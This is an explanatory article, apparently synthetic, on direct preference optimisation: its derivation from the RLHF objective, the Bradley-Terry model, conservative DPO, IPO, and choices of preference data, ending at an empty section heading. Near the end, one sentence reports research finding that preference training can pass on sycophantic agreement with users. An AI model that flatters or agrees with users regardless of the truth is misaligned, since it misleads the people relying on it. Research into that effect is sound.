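# Direct preference optimisation and its constrained maximum-likelihood variants

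## Preference data, likelihood and constraints

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. Training adjusts the model's own probabilities to fit the labels as well as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used until then to fit language models to people's judgements.

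The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so training can lower the probability of both, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Constrained variants also use maximum likelihood but require the trained model to meet a condition, such as a minimum probability for the preferred response or a limit on expected harm.

### The probability of a response

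A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

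T is the number of tokens in the response, and π is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions. Here it is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Real responses often run to hundreds of tokens, and the product can become too small to store. For 500 tokens at 0.5 each, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The short response has a natural log-probability of −2.41 and the long one −347. Taking logs preserves the order of probabilities and turns a ratio of two probabilities into a difference, the form DPO uses. Because the log of a probability is never above zero, adding a token never raises the total, so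 long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones whatever their quality.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Researchers used such comparisons to train agents in simulated environments before applying the method to language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compares short segments of an agent's behaviour, and these comparisons replace the environment's numerical reward.

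In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text by asking labellers to pick the best of four continuations. They had first tried absolute scores, but people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently, and experiments on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post at a time and released 64,832 of these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

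Labellers often disagree. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with their hired labellers on 77%, even after considerable effort on instructions and feedback. Some disagreement would remain however well the labellers were trained, because many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality. It is therefore better to treat a label as one noisy observation than as a fact about the pair.

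Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods are synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs to determine which response is preferred and which is rejected. The biases of such judges include a preference for long answers and for text that resembles their own output. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, instead used a 32-billion-parameter model to write the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family to write the rejected ones, so the label depends on the size of the model that wrote the response.

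### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from noisy comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all work in this field uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i above zero, and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives the form used for language models:

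P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the response with the higher reward is preferred with probability 0.73 if the difference is 1, 0.88 if it is 2 and 0.95 if it is 3. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward difference and the labellers judged independently, that rate would correspond to a preference probability of about 0.84, or a reward difference of about 1.6.

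Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves each probability unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 101 and 100. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. This is harmless when ranking responses to one prompt, and it allows a term that is hard to compute to cancel in the derivation of DPO.

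The assumption is strong. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.73, and B to C with probability 0.73, the model forces a probability of 0.88 for A over C. If a majority prefers C to A, no set of scores can represent all three judgements. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on the website of Lambert's book, lists several ways real preferences break the rules behind a single score: they drift over time, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. The model nevertheless remains a useful approximation.

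### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood sets the unknown quantities in a model to the values that make the recorded data most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. If p is the probability of heads, the probability of that particular sequence of tosses is p⁷(1−p)³, and its logarithm is 7 log p + 3 log(1−p). Both peak at p = 0.7, the maximum-likelihood estimate.

With preference pairs, the data are the labels and the unknowns are the rewards, or the parameters of a neural network that computes them. Each pair contributes the log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Averaging over the dataset and reversing the sign gives a loss for training to minimise:

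loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

A pair adds 0.31 to the sum before averaging if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 1.31 if the preferred response's reward is lower by 1. The penalty thus grows with the size of the error, while pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing.

Maximum likelihood can give extreme estimates when there are few data. If a coin lands heads on its only toss, the estimated probability of heads is 1. Similarly, if a pair of answers has only one label, the likelihood of that label keeps rising as the reward difference in favour of the preferred answer grows, because σ approaches 1 without reaching it. Reward models are partly protected because all pairs share one set of parameters and developers commonly train on the data only once. Developers can also guard against extreme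 estimates deliberately, by restricting which estimates the procedure may return.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained maximum likelihood selects, from the candidates that meet a stated condition, the one that makes the data most probable. For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and the mint never produces a coin whose probability of heads, p, is above 0.6. The log-likelihood rises until p = 0.7, so the best permitted value is the limit itself, 0.6. With a limit of 0.8, the estimate would stay at 0.7.

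A Lagrange multiplier turns such a condition into a term of the objective. Instead of forbidding values above 0.6, one charges a price λ for each unit of p above the limit and maximises

7 log p + 3 log(1−p) − λ(p − 0.6)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so 7/p − 3/(1−p) = λ. Setting p = 0.6 gives λ = 4.17. With this multiplier, the unrestricted maximum of the penalised problem is at 0.6, the same answer as the constrained problem. The multiplier also measures how fast the best attainable log-likelihood rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 0.6 to 0.61 would increase that log-likelihood by about 0.04, roughly λ times 0.01. When the limit is 0.8 and does not bind, the multiplier is zero.

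The equivalence holds only for the right value of λ. With λ = 2 the maximum falls at p = 0.65, which violates the limit, and with λ = 10 it falls at 0.45, far lower than the limit requires. A hard constraint must hold, whereas a soft penalty only lowers the objective as the violation grows. Someone who picks λ by hand is using a soft penalty and learns only afterwards how far the result is from the limit. To enforce a constraint, an algorithm has to adjust λ as it runs, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. This procedure is sure to work for the coin, because the log-likelihood has a single smooth peak, but it is not guaranteed to work for the parameters of a neural network.

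### KL divergence and the RLHF objective

The constraint that matters most in preference training concerns how far the policy may move from its starting point. Its usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a frozen starting model π_ref, called the reference policy, the divergence for a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) × log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of π to π_ref over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.37, but it would be 0.51 with the two distributions swapped, so the order matters. When π comes first, a response that π has almost stopped producing adds very little to the divergence,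 however common it was under π_ref. A response that π produces often and π_ref almost never produces adds a lot.

RLHF begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses, and this model serves as the reference policy. Two stages follow.

Developers first fit a reward model by taking a copy of the language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups to test how well such models predict the choices of people whose data they weren't trained on. The models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

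The second stage trains the policy to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the prompts come from a dataset, the responses come from the policy itself, and β sets how strongly departure from the reference policy counts against it. Generating text means picking discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Developers use reinforcement learning instead, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO): the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Each response in effect earns its reward minus β times its log-ratio. If a response has a reward of 2 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to produce it, the net reward is 1.77 at β = 0.1 and −0.30 at β = 1.

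Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores are unreliable elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues showed that, on a task that rewarded positive sentiment, policies that moved further from the original model received more reward but produced less natural text.

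The objective has the same form as the penalised coin problem, with expected reward in place of the log-likelihood and β in place of λ. A fixed β determines how heavily divergence is penalised, but doesn't fix how far the policy diverges. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore turned the soft penalty into an approximate constraint by choosing a target divergence and adjusting β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when below.

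Rafailov and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford University, introduced DPO in May 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. DPO simplifies this pipeline by removing the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate responses during training. A PPO run involves up to four networks, which are the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. The original experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, the developers of much larger models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B, later adopted DPO or a variant of it. DPO keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy and β,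 and combines them in a single loss derived from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

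## Deriving the training loss from preferences

In theory, an exact formula gives the best policy for the second stage of RLHF under any reward function. Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward function for which a given policy is best. DPO uses this reward function to turn the Bradley-Terry loss on rewards into a loss on the policy.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is to choose π so as to maximise

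E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over responses drawn from π, so the two terms combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), everything then fits inside one logarithm, and the task becomes to minimise

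E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not in general sum to 1. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The partition function Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards and the reference policy but not on π, so only the divergence matters. The divergence has a minimum of zero, reached only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

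Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, Z is 1.86 and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With β = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and with β = 0.1 the better response has a probability above 0.9999.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

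### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the two-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and log Z is 0.62. Adding log Z to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

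P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and fit it by maximum likelihood. The expression inside σ is β times the margin, which is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is therefore

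L_DPO = −average of log σ(β × margin)

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio, which is the response's implicit reward. Training needs no second stage of optimisation, because the model that defines the implicit reward is already the best policy for it. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry.

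### What the substitution assumes

The derivation requires β to be positive. It also requires the reference policy to give every response a nonzero probability, since otherwise the ratio is undefined. Language models meet this second condition in principle, although many of the probabilities are tiny.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences the model can express. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of reward functions related in this way contains one that equals β times a log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the example, that reward function assigns rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0.

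A more demanding assumption is that the policy can take any form. The derivation treats the probabilities for each prompt as freely adjustable, but a neural network computes all of them from one set of parameters. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* examines how such limits affect the equivalence with RLHF.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF depends less on the Bradley-Terry model than the derivation suggests. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two methods share the same best policy even when preferences don't fit the model, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. If people's preferences are circular, for example, both methods arrive at the same imperfect set of scores.

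The DPO loss can be derived from more than one objective. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives it from an objective that penalises divergence only on the responses in the dataset.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the derivation. It replaces the KL penalty with any member of a broad family of measures called Bregman divergences, and Bradley-Terry with a general model of choice in which people may decline to choose. The normalising term, which is hard to compute, still cancels. KL does have a practical advantage. When there are more than two possible responses, it is the only penalty in the family for which a response's implicit reward depends only on that response's probability. Any other penalty also requires the probabilities of responses outside the pair being compared.

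### The gradient and one worked pair

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference policy's terms are constants, so the gradient is

∇L_DPO = −average of β σ(−β × margin) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracketed term combines a direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response with one that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. The factor in front, β σ(−β × margin), weights the pair. Its σ term is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite label. The weight is close to β when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

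Consider a pair for which β = 0.1 and the log-probabilities are as follows.

| | Policy | Reference policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | −50 | −47 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, and β times the margin is 0.5. The model therefore gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474 and the weight is 0.1 × 0.378 = 0.038. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.05. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −5, the loss 0.974 and the weight 0.062.

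Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, gives a four-line implementation that does the subtractions in a different order. It takes the log-probability gap under the policy, −40 − (−50) = 10, and subtracts the gap under the reference policy, −42 − (−47) = 5. This order shows that any preference the reference policy already had is not counted in the policy's favour. Here the preferred response was already about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as the rejected one before training.

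The coefficient β scales every update and also determines how quickly a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. With β = 0.5, a new pair has a weight of 0.25, five times its weight with β = 0.1. At a margin of 5, the weight is 0.038 with either value of β.

The fading of the weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler method without the weight, which raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, can make a language model degenerate. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

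### Many labels and one label

Suppose n people compare responses A and B, and k of them prefer A. If m is the margin of A over B, the log-likelihood of their labels is

k log σ(βm) + (n − k) log σ(−βm)

This is the problem of estimating a coin's probability of heads, with σ(βm) as that probability. The maximum is at σ(βm) = k/n, so

m = (1/β) × log(k / (n − k))

With many labels, DPO estimates the share of people who prefer A, converts it to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's) and divides by β to get the best margin. If 8 of 10 people prefer A and β = 0.1, the best margin is 13.9, which makes the policy's odds of producing A rather than B about a million times those of the reference policy.

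An 80% preference for A over B corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39, but the policy won't necessarily produce A 80% of the time. It would do so if β = 1, the reference policy assigned both responses equal probability, and no other response were possible. A low β shifts the policy strongly towards the higher-reward response, even when the difference in reward is modest.

A standard preference dataset contains one label per pair. With n = k = 1 there is no finite optimum, just as for a reward difference with a single label, because log σ(βm) keeps rising with m. Changing β only changes the scale on which m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if one response always beats the other in the data, the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability however large β is, so the KL penalty has no influence on the optimum.

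Collecting several labels per pair reduces the problem but does not remove it. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a policy with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The dataset had one label for each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 training steps, the policy trained with DPO produced only *a* at every penalty strength they tried, and the results were almost identical across ten random seeds.

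The same dataset would also drive the rewards in RLHF to infinity if a reward model fitted it perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this does not happen in practice because developers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit and give finite scores. Because the rewards are finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

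This problem is less severe for language models than for the three-response policy, because shared parameters and short training runs limit it, as they do in reward models. But unless labels on similar pairs conflict, the margin stops growing only when training ends. Its final size then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, which makes β harder to interpret as the strength of the penalty on divergence.

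### Soft labels: conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed, assumes that each label is wrong with some probability ε. Instead of treating the recorded label as certain, it gives it a weight of 1 − ε and gives the opposite label a weight of ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(β × margin) − ε log σ(−β × margin)

Machine-learning practitioners call this label smoothing. The formula has the same form as the likelihood of many labels, with 1 − ε as the share in favour of the preferred response, so it has a finite optimum:

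target margin = (1/β) × log((1 − ε) / ε)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is 10 × log 9, or about 22. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign, and training reduces the margin. The pair in the worked example has a margin of 5, well below the target, and its weight is 0.028, compared with 0.038 under DPO.

Under the formula that Asadi and colleagues give for the optimum, a margin of 22 means that the policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one must be 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times the reference policy's odds. If this change is spread evenly over two responses of 100 tokens each, the probability of each token changes by only about 12%.

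An ε of 0.1 may be too low for real data. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant loss, cites many studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous. With β = 0.1, the target is 13.9 at a rate of 20% and 4.1 at 40%. *ROPO* also cites a finding that a 10% increase in noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

Conservative DPO guards against overconfidence, but it does not recover the error-free labels. Suppose 8 of 10 labels favour A and each label had a 10% chance of being flipped. The true share in favour of A would be about 87.5%, which corresponds to a margin of 19.5 at β = 0.1. Plain DPO gives a margin of 13.9. Conservative DPO gives 10.5, which is further from the true value because it smooths labels that the errors have already moved closer to an even split. Its advantage is greatest when there is only a single label, for which plain DPO has no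 finite target.

The method also uses one ε for the whole dataset, although people are more likely to mislabel a close comparison than an obvious one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) proposes a loss in which the chance of a flipped label varies from pair to pair.

### Squared loss: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the runaway margin to using log-odds as the reward. Log-odds have no upper limit. They are 2.2 for a preference share of 90%, 4.6 for 99% and infinite for 100%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the share itself. The objective becomes the probability that a response from the policy beats one from the policy that generated the data, minus β (τ in their paper) times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its influence even when every label agrees.

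The algebra that gave π* applies here too, with the probability of winning as the reward. The best margin between two responses is the difference between their probabilities of winning, divided by β. Estimating those probabilities would need another model, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that regressing the margin on the raw labels has the same optimum. Each pair enters the regression twice. With the preferred response first the target is 1/β, and with the order reversed it is 0. The two squared errors combine, up to a constant, into

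L_IPO = average of (margin − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is 5. The worked pair's margin is already at that target, so IPO would not change it, while DPO and conservative DPO would both continue to widen it.

β now controls the result directly. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the same one. IPO gives that response a probability of 0.993 with β = 0.1, 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.51 with β = 10, whereas the optimum under DPO is 1 in each case. In the three-response experiment, IPO likewise kept the policy from collapsing onto a single response when the penalty was strong.

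Unlike the logistic loss, the squared loss has the drawback of rising on both sides of its target. With β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 has the same loss as one with a margin of 0, although the policy has learned the first label and not the second. Zhou and colleagues show that any loss that strictly falls as the margin grows is compatible with their general theory of choice, even if it is not convex. IPO's loss does not meet that condition, and they note that researchers in supervised learning have long known that losses that fail it cause trouble in optimisation. Their framework includes a version that stays at zero once the margin passes the target. IPO's loss deliberately rises past the target, however, to keep the policy near the reference policy.

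The target is also relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's loss targets a fixed improvement on that policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the gap is −8, so that the rejected response is much more probable under the reference policy, a margin of 5 brings it only to −3. The loss is then zero, even though the rejected response is still more probable.

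### Three classifiers on one margin

Asadi and colleagues show that DPO, conservative DPO and IPO are all forms of binary classification, where the two classes are "the first response won" and "the second response won". The predicted probability of the recorded label is σ(β × margin), so β × margin is its log-odds. The three methods differ in their target probability and in how they measure the error.

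DPO uses a target probability of 1 and cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which here is the negative log-likelihood. Conservative DPO also uses cross-entropy, but with a target of 1 − ε. IPO uses a target log-odds of 1/2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, and squares the difference between the predicted log-odds and that target. This is the same as the IPO loss above, up to a constant factor of β².

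The table compares them for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, with m denoting the margin. In the last column, 8 of 10 labels favour the same response.

| Method | Target probability | Loss on one label | Best margin, one label | Best margin, 8 of 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −log σ(βm) | no finite value | 13.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.9 | −0.9 log σ(βm) − 0.1 log σ(−βm) | 22 | 10.5 |
| IPO | 0.62 | (βm − 1/2)² | 5 | 3 |

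IPO is more cautious than its derivation might suggest. Its target for a single label is the same as conservative DPO's with ε = 0.38, which is close to the top of the range of noise rates that *ROPO* cites. That is strong regularisation for a developer who believes that most labels are right. Lowering β raises the target margin but leaves the target probability at 0.62.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a family of losses, each a convex function of the margin. The logistic function gives DPO, the squared function gives IPO, and the hinge function, which is flat beyond a threshold, gives an earlier method called SLiC. The shape of the function determines how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and Tang and colleagues find that this effect differs from that of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.

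The target can also vary between pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) takes it from a separate reward model, so that a close comparison has a smaller target margin than a clear one. Since that reward model may be wrong, the method has a pessimistic version that maximises the worst-case improvement over a set of plausible reward models. The method reintroduces the separate reward model that DPO had removed, but its targets are finite and reflect the strength of each preference.

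This kind of classifier constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. In the worked pair, lowering the log-probabilities from −40 and −50 to −60 and −70 would leave the margin at 5 and the loss at 0.474, even though both responses would become about 500 million times less likely.

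## Setting up a training run

A developer who trains with DPO chooses a starting checkpoint, a set of preference pairs, β, a learning rate, the number of passes over the data and a way of handling response length. Poor choices can cancel the benefit of training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting produced a model estimated to beat its starting checkpoint in 73% of comparisons. The worst settings left the model weaker than the checkpoint.

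### The starting checkpoint and reference policy

The starting checkpoint is normally also the reference policy. Each pair's margin is therefore measured relative to that checkpoint's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, even when the checkpoint gives the rejected response the higher probability.

The best policy is a reweighted version of the reference policy, so the checkpoint should already give reasonable probability to responses like the preferred ones. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) used one dataset that had comparisons but no demonstrations, so they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and then ran DPO from the result.

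The reference policy never changes during a run, so a developer can compute and store its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory. The stored values are valid only if training uses the same prompt format and cuts long responses at the same point.

### Where the responses come from

Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if people or other models did. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) worked out how the choice between them affects the updates. A small step of gradient descent raises a response's probability if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins a smaller share. The change is proportional to the difference between the actual and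 predicted shares, and to how often the response appears in the data.

At the start of training, the predicted win rate is 50% for every response, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes more probable. If its predicted win rate later overshoots to 75%, training lowers its probability, even though most judges prefer it. DPO cannot directly make a good kind of answer more probable if it is missing from the pairs, because a response that never appears in the data gets no update of its own.

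The analysis treats the probability of each response as separately adjustable, but training a neural network changes the probabilities of similar responses together. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as predicted. After one step on a batch, many preferred responses had become less probable.

On-policy pairs are useful because they cover what the model actually produces, including its typical mistakes. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent for research tasks, has the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times and scores the attempts. It then pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task, and keeps only those in which the preferred attempt has a strictly higher score. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

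A developer can also repeat the process, generating new responses after each round and making the latest policy the new reference policy. Kim and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the preferred responses in a standard dataset with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and a second round raised the figure to 58.6%. Because each round penalises only movement away from the latest reference policy, the total distance from the original model can keep growing.

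Opinion has shifted on how much on-policy data matters. Lambert describes evidence from around 2024 that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 later got good results from pairs written by two other models.

Preference pairs usually need filtering, whatever their source. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets violate reward coherence, meaning that a reward model's scores do not support the label. The value of a pair also depends on the model being trained (*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025). Morimura and colleagues propose a filter that accounts for this. Before each pass over the data, the policy answers every prompt, and a reward model scores both its answer and the preferred response. The filter drops the pair if the policy's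 answer scores higher. They focus on the preferred response because making a poor one more likely takes probability away from better answers, while suppressing one good response leaves many alternatives. Their experiments used small models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

### How far apart the responses should be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss for a given dataset. If π_w(y|x) is the probability that response y appears as the preferred response, π_l(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one, and the two responses are independent draws, then

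π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

If a response is twice as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones, its probability doubles at β = 1 and increases 1,024-fold at β = 0.1, before rescaling. If preferred and rejected responses are nearly alike, the ratio of the two frequencies is close to 1 for every response, and the model has almost nothing to learn.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 family of open models, reports that updating an older data pipeline with a stronger judge and stronger generators brought no gain. The developers suspected that nearly all the responses had become good. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4. Training on pairs of responses from a large model and a small one, with no judge, gave 57.6. Combining the two kinds of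 data gave 60.4, compared with 51.9 before preference training.

Pan and colleagues found, by contrast, that the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the preferred ones stayed the same, while better preferred responses consistently helped. The results are compatible if some gap in quality between preferred and rejected responses is necessary but a larger one adds little. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced pairing a strong model with a weak one, likewise found that gains rise with the gap and then level off. Once the gap is clear, effort is better spent improving the preferred responses.

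Using the same two generators for every pair is also risky, because the ratio π_w/π_l then measures how much more likely one generator is to write a text than the other. The loss therefore rewards any trait that distinguishes them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

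Curci and colleagues took a dataset built with many generator models and a judge, kept its prompts, and regenerated the answers using one pair of generators at a time and no judge. For the 1-billion-parameter model that the prompts were designed for, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 percentage points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. In one single-pair dataset, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to maths problems. Using nine generators, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of the four models tested, but the results stayed well below those from the original data.

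*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a related risk, that preference data on neutral topics can pass on a tendency to agree with the user. *Olmo 3* reports a gain from single-pair data, so such biases do not always outweigh the benefit. Mixing generators and labelling methods, as its developers did, is still safer.

### β and the learning rate

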